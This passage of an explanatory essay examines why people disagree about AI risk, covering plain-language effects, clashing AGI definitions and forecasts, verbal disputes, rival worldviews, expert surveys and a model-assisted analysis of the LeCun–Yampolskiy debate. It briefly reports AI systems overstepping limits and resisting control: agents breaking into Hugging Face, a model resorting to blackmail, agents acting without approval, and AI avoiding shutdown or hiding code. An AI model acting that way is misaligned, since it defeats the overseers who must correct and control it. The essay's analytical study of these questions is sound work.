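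The experiment's finding about definitions is limited because participants had to use the mouse to see each one. Those who didn't saw the same text as participants who were given no definitions. Explaining a term within the sentence might work better. The researchers also did not measure comprehension, so people who found the jargon unpleasant may have understood it just as well. Bullock and colleagues estimate that plain wording, by making the text easier to read and readers less resistant, lowered perceived risk by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish that one of these reactions caused the next.

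Text that is easy to read can also make non-experts too confident in judging its claims. Lisa Scharrer, a psychologist then at the University of Münster, and her colleagues call this the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an early experiment in which people read arguments for medical claims, either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the translated version agreed with the claims more, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert. The medical question was equally hard in both versions, so readers seem to have taken understanding the words as a sign that they could judge the claim.

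Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that Scharrer's team found the same pattern when 73 Germans read articles written for lay readers or for experts. A columnist in Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected that the sample was small, but other teams have since found the effect with different materials. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of four studies. Those who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them, even if they had first watched a video meant to counter the bias.

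Their review of earlier work suggests caution about the easiness effect. In one experiment, the effect appeared only when the text agreed with what people already believed. In others, people found texts more credible when they included references and details of method, so a difficult article can also impress people.

Shulman treats the extra confidence as a benefit, while Scharrer treats it as a danger. Todd (2020), in *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought*, quotes Shulman saying that colloquial language about issues such as immigration policy gives people "more confidence in their political opinions". Both can be right, because people need confidence for different things. Citizens have to vote on immigration whether or not they are experts, and feeling stupid may keep them from voting. But someone who reads a clear article about how training might give an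 AI hidden goals understands the claim but still has no way to check it.

Neither group of researchers appears to have tested texts about AI and human extinction. The jargon experiment came closest, with self-driving cars and surgical robots, but we can't infer from its results how people would react to a warning. In that experiment, resisting the text went together with fearing the technology, whereas resisting a warning about AI would go together with fearing AI less. Jargon might make AI seem stranger and more dangerous, or it might make the warning easier to dismiss.

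### One question, three dates

Plain language doesn't help much when specialists mean different things by the same word. The clearest case is the question "When will AGI arrive?" On 26 October 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast the first "weakly general AI" for September 2027 and the first "general AI system" for November 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050.

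An early version of Metaculus's question about weakly general AI was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so the site used to call such a system AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* and Longterm Wiki give the tougher criteria for the "general AI system".

| Forecast | What one system must do | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
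|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass for human in a typed conversation; score 90% on a test of common-sense language puzzles; match the 75th percentile of students in SAT maths; learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general AI system" | Pass for human for two hours with judges trying to catch it out; assemble a model car; average 90% on exam questions in many subjects; solve 90% of a set of coding problems at the first attempt | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
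| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |

The gap of just over three years between the two Metaculus dates probably comes almost entirely from the questions' different definitions. Each question has about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, many of them presumably the same people, but the test in one question is much harder.

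It is harder to tell how much of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus's forecast for a general system and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for AGI comes from disagreement about the future. The different definitions could explain all of it. Someone could consistently expect a system that chats, codes and builds a model car in 2030, and one that outdoes excellent lawyers, accountants and researchers at nearly all their desk work only in 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a model could meet Metaculus's definition without being able to do most remote jobs. An AI that replaced every office worker would also fail Metaculus's definition if it couldn't assemble the model car, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require.

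A change of wording can shift forecasts by almost 70 years. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that AI could do any task a human can, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that it could do any occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the respondents evidently did not reason from the definitions alone.

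People also disagree about when AGI will arrive when they use the same definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, considered one definition of AGI. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, a gap that must come from their forecasts rather than the definition. Forecasts also change while the question stays the same. The Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) also listed an estimate for the general system, which was June 2033 in late October 2025 and November 2030 a year later.

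Different definitions could explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2050, but different expectations about AI progress probably explain part of it. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. These forecasters may expect faster progress than the institute's panel does. Measuring that difference would require asking both groups at the same time, using the same definition.

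The 2050 date is conditional, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The institute asked its panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming they do. The median expert put the chance at 80%. For an unconditional chance of 50%, the conditional forecast must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% it gives for 2050 and the 75% it gives for 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. The calculation is rough because both figures are medians across a group, but anyone who reports 2050 as the year experts expect AGI is giving a date about seven years earlier than the unconditional forecast.

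Careful forecasters can be loose with definitions too. In a footnote to the same article, the institute describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Metaculus's forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from the September 2027 date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first general AI system. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, but a reader who relied on the names alone would think superintelligence was coming before general intelligence.

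### Taking the word away

Suppose Maya says that a new model is AGI and Tom says it isn't. They may disagree about the model, or only about the word. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a test for telling which in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who see that the answer depends on the meaning have nothing left to argue about.

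To apply the test, Maya and Tom stop using the disputed word and its synonyms. They then look for a claim they still disagree about without those words, where resolving the disagreement would help settle the original argument. If they find one, their dispute is at least partly about the world, and they can argue about that claim instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably about the word.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice in a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, now on LessWrong, the Rationalists' website. He named the technique after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or its obvious relatives. In one of his examples, two people arguing over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound can stop once one says "vibrations in the air" and the other says "something that somebody hears". The technique would also have helped with "superintelligence"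 in his own book. Yudkowsky recommends it for thinking alone too, because people can use a word for years without noticing that they have no clear meaning for it.

Maya and Tom now have to do without "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level". They agree that the model can pass for human in conversation and do well in a maths exam, but couldn't do an accountant's job for a month without help. They had no disagreement about the model, because Maya was using something like Metaculus's weaker definition and Tom something like the Forecasting Research Institute's. If Maya had instead thought the model could do the accountant's job, they would have disagreed about it, and could have found out who was right by giving it a month's accounts to do.

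The same test can show that an apparent agreement is false. Two people may both say that AGI will be dangerous, one thinking of a chatbot that helps criminals and the other of a machine that takes over governments. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement, and it is another reason to be cautious about counting signatures on a statement about "AI". People also mean different things by "doom".

A warning about AI often doesn't need a disputed term such as "AGI". People could see that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without deciding whether the agents were AGI. A newcomer who hears that AGI could kill everyone can ask what the system would have to be able to do, and then whether anything like it exists.

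The test works less well when something depends on the word itself. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. OpenAI and Microsoft could not do that with "AGI", because parts of their contract, including how long OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so. Chalmers makes an exception for laws and contracts, and for words such as "terrorism" that change people's attitudes to whatever they describe. "AGI" may be such a word as well, since a headline announcing its arrival could influence investors and voters even if everybody agreed about what the model could do.

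The replacement words can also be vague. Maya and Tom may agree that the model "does an accountant's job" and then find that Tom expects it to deal with angry clients. They can bar that phrase too and try again, but the test has no rule for when to stop.

The test is harder to apply if Tom says that the model isn't AGI because it doesn't really understand anything. Maya bars "understand", then bars "think", "grasp" and "know what it is talking about" as synonyms. Tom may then have no words left for what he means. The simple version of the test would imply that he and Maya were only arguing about a word. But Chalmers warns that people can run out of vocabulary while a real disagreement remains, as they would in a language whose only moral word was "good". He thinks this happens rarely in English, and only with very basic concepts. Whether understanding is one of those concepts is a philosophical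 question, so Maya can't tell from the test whether Tom has found a limit of the model or has just run out of words.

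## Worldviews behind the arguments

Two people can agree on what their terms mean and still expect different futures. Suppose Maya and Tom, who argued over whether a model was AGI, both accept that next year's version can do an accountant's job for a month without help. Maya expects that such systems will be running companies within a few years and that humans will then lose control of them. Tom expects accountancy firms to spend decades working out how to use them. Testing the model again won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what kind of thing AI is.

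A worldview is a set of background assumptions that determines which evidence seems relevant and which comparisons seem apt. People can also reach the same opinions because of their values, political ideology or financial interests. Among people who oppose a slowdown, an engineer might think AI will spread too slowly to need one, which is part of a worldview. A doctor might fear losing control of AI but care more about patients who would die waiting for new drugs. A libertarian might oppose regulating almost anything, and an investor might own shares in Nvidia. Evidence that AI was spreading fast should make the engineer reconsider, but it wouldn't change the libertarian's principles or the investor's financial interest.

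### AI as a tool that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor named their worldview in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" in a special sense that includes electricity and the internet. A normal technology can transform the world, but it takes decades and people stay in control of it. In 2026, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* quoted Narayanan as including threats to humanity's existence among the "valid things to worry about".

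Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws and new ways of running a firm. A breakthrough can therefore take decades to reach most workplaces.

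*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments and firms have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. The argument depends most on the assumption that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. If a new drug still needs years of trials on patients, an AI can't remove that delay by improving its own design.

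Their evidence is mostly about institutions that adopted AI late or badly. The software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, as they explain in the version of the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They also cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

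Narayanan and Kapoor give less weight to benchmark scores, since a model can pass a test and still be of little use in a job. They also discount thought experiments about superintelligence, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. They say the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that technology has always increased people's power.

### AI as an agent that may escape

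Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives an AI preferences its developers did not choose and cannot predict. They also assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be powerful enough to defeat humanity. On this view, a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They add that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

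Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and nobody could easily have predicted that it would produce a species that enjoys ice cream. They also compare developers to people who try to enslave young dragons. How quickly the dragons grow up makes little difference, because the adults can burn their owners either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI systems misbehaving although nobody asked them to. Their examples include an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reproduces this list in order to attack it. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of everyday chatbots because companies repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly.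 They consider it weak evidence of what the models would do with more power.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group answered Narayanan and Kapoor's sepsis example with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The sepsis example involved software that a hospital must approve and install, while the study looked at what doctors do without asking the hospital. Both sides can be right about hospitals, so neither example settles their disagreement over whether cautious institutions or the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted.

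### Present harms and corporate power

People who put present harms first see AI mainly as something that powerful companies do to everyone else. They assume that the company is the agent to watch and that people should judge AI by its effects so far. Their evidence includes facial recognition and hiring software that repeats the biases in its training data, mass surveillance, and the environmental harm from data centres. They discount claims about machines that nobody has built. A respondent in one survey of AI experts wrote that the pressing risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

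Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* bluntly claims that AI's success depends on creating a permanent underclass. The writer concedes that there is little evidence yet that AI can put large numbers of people out of work, but warns readers that anyone who says the real conflict is elsewhere is probably trying to sell them an AI startup. A reader who followed that advice would dismiss every objection as a sales pitch, and so could never learn that the writer was wrong.

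Someone can hold this view together with either of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, but their argument does not extend to laws against deepfakes or environmental damage, according to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship. People who fear that an AI could escape control can also hold this view, because a company would have built that AI.

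The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits all three worldviews. Yudkowsky and Soares could point to agents pursuing an aim nobody gave them. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a security failure that better containment and outside auditing would make less likely. Someone worried about corporate power would notice that one company's experiment harmed another company and that the public never saw the logs.

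### Placing people on the map

A newcomer who wants to know where a speaker stands can start with Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide from the American public radio network NPR. The factions it describes differ in more than worldview, and the last column of the table is meant to show this.

| Faction in NPR's guide | People it names | Position | What chiefly sets it apart |
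|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Build AI fast with little regulation; the tech right also wants to beat China | Ideology, and a forecast of large benefits |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson | AI threatens jobs, children and traditional values | Ideology |
| Safetyists | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo | Advanced AI may kill everyone | Worldview |
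| Effective altruists | Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky | The same danger, with particular concern for future generations | Worldview and a value |
| AI ethics | Timnit Gebru | Deal with the harm AI already does | Worldview and a value |
| AI as a normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor coined the name | AI is powerful but people can control it | Worldview |

Some of these distinctions are slight. The guide separates effective altruists from safetyists mainly by what they do, with effective altruists funding safety research and safetyists carrying it out and campaigning. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the split between ethics and alignment a false binary.

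People who support the same AI policy may not share a worldview or an ideology. In September 2026 Bannon appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, to demand restrictions on AI, though Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI. One person can also believe conflicting narratives. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) notes that many of the big players believe both that the world must slow down to keep control of AI and that America must speed up to beat China.

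People also change their positions. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, had softened his position by mid-2025, and agreed in September 2026 that development should slow. Readers can use a label to predict what someone will probably say at the moment, but it is a poor substitute for asking what that person assumes.

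### Does calling it a worldview answer it?

Sigal Samuel (2025) concludes in her Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, that Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics offer two worldviews, each made of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually compare an argument with its counterargument, but here each side's case seemed compelling until she turned to the other's. She compares the experience to the duck-rabbit illusion, in which the same lines look like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. Because the parts of a worldview support one another, a reader who takes in the whole may not notice that one of them is faulty. She recommends taking both worldviews apart and asking whether we need a different one.

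The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed an "accumulative" account of existential risk, in which smaller harms from AI, such as security failures and the erosion of political and economic institutions, build up and interact until society is too weak to survive a shock it could once have absorbed. No single machine takes over. Someone who accepts this account can take gradual change and present harms seriously without having to rule out catastrophe. The account also needs evidence of its own, since societies often repair one kind of damage before the next arrives.

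Samuel's picture describes well what reading both sides is like, but whether people kept control of AI will be a matter of fact within some decades, unlike whether the drawing is really a duck. Her title also suggests a contrast between worldviews and arguments, but people with a worldview can still make arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", which is not a reason to reject it.

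Commentators on both sides explain why people hold a belief when they should address whether it is true. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats warnings about AI as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties" and therefore of less concern to policymakers. In *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong writer suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if both explanations are correct, both beliefs could still be true, just as a claim isn't false because Rationalists make it. Naming a worldview is useful when it helps readers find a specific assumption to question, such as that intelligence brings power.

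### The charge that nothing could refute it

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more serious accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, that no observation could count against their view. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their own work. They therefore have an interest in the answer, but their argument is still worth considering.

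Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a hostile chatbot as evidence of alien drives, but say a friendly one was only trained to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies are compatible with a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence. They add that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human, so such misbehaviour does not show that AI minds are alien.

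Readers can use probability theory to check the accusation. If an observation would raise someone's confidence in a theory, not making that observation must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a reader gives the theory of alien drives a 50% chance, and thinks a test would catch a model blackmailing someone 10% of the time if the theory is true and 5% if it is false. Catching the model would raise the reader's estimate to 67%, while not catching it would lower the estimate to 49%.

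Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore legitimately treat blackmail as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Weak evidence also adds up, so after twenty clean tests the same reader should be down to 25%, if the tests are independent. They may not be, because the same training could have taught a model to pass all twenty.

When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, defenders of the extinction case replied in the comments. One argued that some dangerous behaviour will appear only once AI is very capable, so the theory predicts its absence now. The same commenter added that a logical argument about a future machine does not fail just because nobody has built it. Another pointed out that an AI's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superintelligence would also be dangerous.

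The defenders are right that experiments are not the only kind of reason to believe a claim. The cookie comparison also assumes part of what is in dispute, since we trust co-workers partly because we know what people are generally like. But a logical argument depends on its premises, and some of these are empirical. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a sharp change from AI that people can still correct to AI that they can't. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, in which developers find and fix problems. They offer Microsoft as an example of something too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world.

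In November 2025, they wrote that models had become dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Texas Public Radio reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed multiple incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved. None of those agents is known to have plotted against humanity, but the incidents make it harder to assume that controllability is steadily improving.

The normal-technology view should face the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and a thesis that fits nearly any pace of change would be hard to refute. They later accepted, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines strong AGI as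 AI that can learn, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a definite prediction, but if the outcome they predict occurred, nobody would survive to confirm it.

### Do the experts really form two camps?

Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in the same field, yet Hinton warns of extinction and LeCun has spent years dismissing such warnings. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the source of such disagreements by surveying 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements about it.

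The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Severin Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

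These are clusters of beliefs, and many people do not fit neatly into one. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked people how well they knew certain ideas, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. He writes in the paper's abstract that 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

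People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

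Field suggests that some people may be sceptical because they don't know the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. In Field's experiment, participants read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and neither passage changed their views much. This result gives the first explanation little support, though one short passage is a weak test of what years of reading might do.

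The sample limits how far these results generalize. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so their average answers are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

### What happens when the two sides talk

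If the disagreement came from not knowing the other side's arguments, long conversations should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

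| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the discussions. The institute also had them look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, while the concerned participants would be reassured if evaluators didn't find this by 2030. Yet participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or one percentage point out of twenty.

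The two groups understood each other's arguments fairly well and largely agreed about the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how to reason about it. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. The groups' median forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The study shows that these habits of thought can persist through weeks of polite argument, but it can't show how common they are because it had only 22 hand-picked participants.

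The joint statement in Asterisk came out of a similar disappointment at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where the teams behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both teams accept that AI could soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks. Neither would be very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should let today's AI control critical systems, and that outside auditors should examine the leading models.

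GPT-6 Astra's strong performance on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 does little to distinguish the two views, because both teams had said in advance that AI might soon master that test. Some people nonetheless took it as evidence against the normal-technology view. Better evidence would be AI taking over whole jobs without the usual delays, or automated AI research running into the outside limits Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The teams said they were working on measures that could show earlier which future was coming.

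They still differ over drastic action. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures motivated by fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Where worldviews come from

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the way of life they favour. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, turned the idea into survey questions that place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. People who prize hierarchy and free markets tend to doubt dangers that would justify regulating business, while egalitarians and communitarians are more willing to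 believe in them.

Kahan's work also predicts that information can polarize people. In a nanotechnology experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2009, people who had read nothing about the subject held similar views of its risks across cultural groups, while those who read balanced information split along cultural lines. If AI follows the same pattern, the public should become more divided as it learns more. The gap that has opened between American liberals and conservatives since 2023 is consistent with that.

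The alliance between Bannon and Sanders fits the theory less well. A defender could say that Sanders fears corporate power, as an egalitarian would, and that Bannon fears for religion and family, as a believer in traditional order would. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both fear and calm in every group is open to the complaint that Barnett and colleagues made about Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, that they can't be falsified.

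O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the idea on AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), with 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for an online master's degree. Individualism and egalitarianism helped predict people's views on using and governing AI, as did a general dislike of risk and a distrust of technology. The study covered six practical uses of AI but not extinction, where culture may matter less. When Politico asked Americans whether AI could destroy humanity, answers differed little by party, though party is only a rough stand-in for cultural values.

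## Telling factual claims, forecasts and value judgements apart

Even if people's values influence which dangers they fear, the dispute over AI risk is not only a clash of values, because people who want the same future can still disagree about what AI will do. The sentence "Companies are racing to build superintelligence, it will escape their control, and they have no right to gamble with everyone's lives" combines a statement about the present, a forecast and a moral judgement. Someone who rejects the sentence might be rejecting any of the three.

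### Five types of premise

Truong, Puranam and Koçak, who study organisations, tried to find out which kinds of claim divide people in the AI debate. Their paper, *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), sorts the premises of an argument into five types. The examples in the table are things a person might say, whether or not they are true.

| Type | What it does | Example | What could resolve a dispute |
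|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Says what a word covers | "An AI is superintelligent only if it can outthink all of humanity together." | Agreeing on a meaning, or dropping the word |
| Factual | Says what is or was the case | "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026." | Records and measurements |
| Forecast | Says what will happen, without saying why | "AI will be running large companies by 2035." | Waiting |
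| Causal | Says what produces or prevents something | "Rewarding an AI for pleasing people teaches it to hide its mistakes." | Experiments and comparisons |
| Evaluative | Says what is good, bad or worth risking | "Faster cures for cancer would not justify a 1% risk of extinction." | Moral argument, bargaining or a vote |

Factual, forecast and causal premises are all empirical claims, since evidence could in principle settle them. An evaluative premise is a value judgement, which evidence alone can't settle. Evidence still matters to value judgements, because people often change their minds about whether something is good after learning what it does.

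A forecast and a causal premise can sound alike. "AI will escape human control by 2040" is a forecast, and nobody can check it before 2040. If the speaker adds "because training rewards AI for hiding its mistakes", researchers can start testing that claim now. Asking "why?" can therefore uncover a part of the dispute that an experiment might help settle.

### How the researchers took arguments apart

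Truong and colleagues applied the five types to the Lex Fridman podcast, in which Fridman interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, usually for two to three hours. They used the first 493 episodes, except two that were unavailable.

Language models carried out most of the analysis. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From the summaries, they extracted each guest's conclusions and supporting premises. Where an argument had a gap, they added the missing premise and marked it as implicit. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

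The models then sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. For three topics (extinction, jobs, and AI's effect on human relationships), the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified a pair as a disagreement only if one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs about extinction as disagreements.

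The models searched each of these pairs for conflicting premises. They also separated root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement, from derivative ones, which do. Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about whether AI can do an accountant's job, and therefore also about whether Tom's firm will need fewer accountants. The second disagreement is derivative because settling the first would resolve it.

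Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working out the arguments in 30 summaries themselves, then reviewing what the models had found in the same summaries. In the latest round, in June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the models can find the arguments in a summary. But the students did not check whether the models had classified each disagreement correctly or picked out the right roots, and the main results depend on those choices.

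### LeCun and Yampolskiy on extinction

One of the pairs consists of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument, eight in Yampolskiy's, and seven places where the two arguments conflict.

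| Disagreement | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root: how AI will develop | Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through slightly smarter systems | AI will keep improving, modify itself and come into contact with malicious people |
| Derived from how AI will develop | Causal | Engineers can add guardrails at each stage | Permanent safety requires complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more |
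| Derived from how AI will develop | Factual | Engineers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | No check on a system's behaviour can be 100% certain, especially if it modifies itself |
| Derived from how AI will develop | Causal | Better AI is more controllable and therefore safer | AI that modifies itself can store some of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee would last |
| Derived from how AI will develop | Causal | AI is like the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades | Permanently safe AI is like a perpetual motion machine |
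| Root: AI against AI | Causal | Good AI systems can fight rogue ones | An existential failure allows no second chance |
| Root: countermeasures | Factual | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | An existential failure allows no second chance |

Truong and colleagues, who point out that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, think the argument comes down to "three specific, researchable questions": whether AI will improve slowly enough for guardrails to keep up, whether good AI could defeat rogue AI, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

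Breaking the argument down this way is useful because someone could easily listen to several hours of conversation and think that LeCun cares less about human survival. But the division into roots and derivatives is doubtful. If Yampolskiy came to agree that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he would still think that permanent safety requires bug-free software and that nobody can produce it. At least some of the four disagreements that the models derived from the forecast would therefore remain, and by the researchers' own test those should be roots.

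The models also seem to have left a value judgement out of their lists of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's premises. LeCun thinks people can manage the risk, and Yampolskiy thinks they can't guarantee safety forever. Both could be right. Turbojets occasionally fail, for example, but people manage the risk well enough to be willing to fly. Someone who accepted both claims would still have to decide how much assurance is enough when everyone's life is at stake.

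### Jobs and companionship

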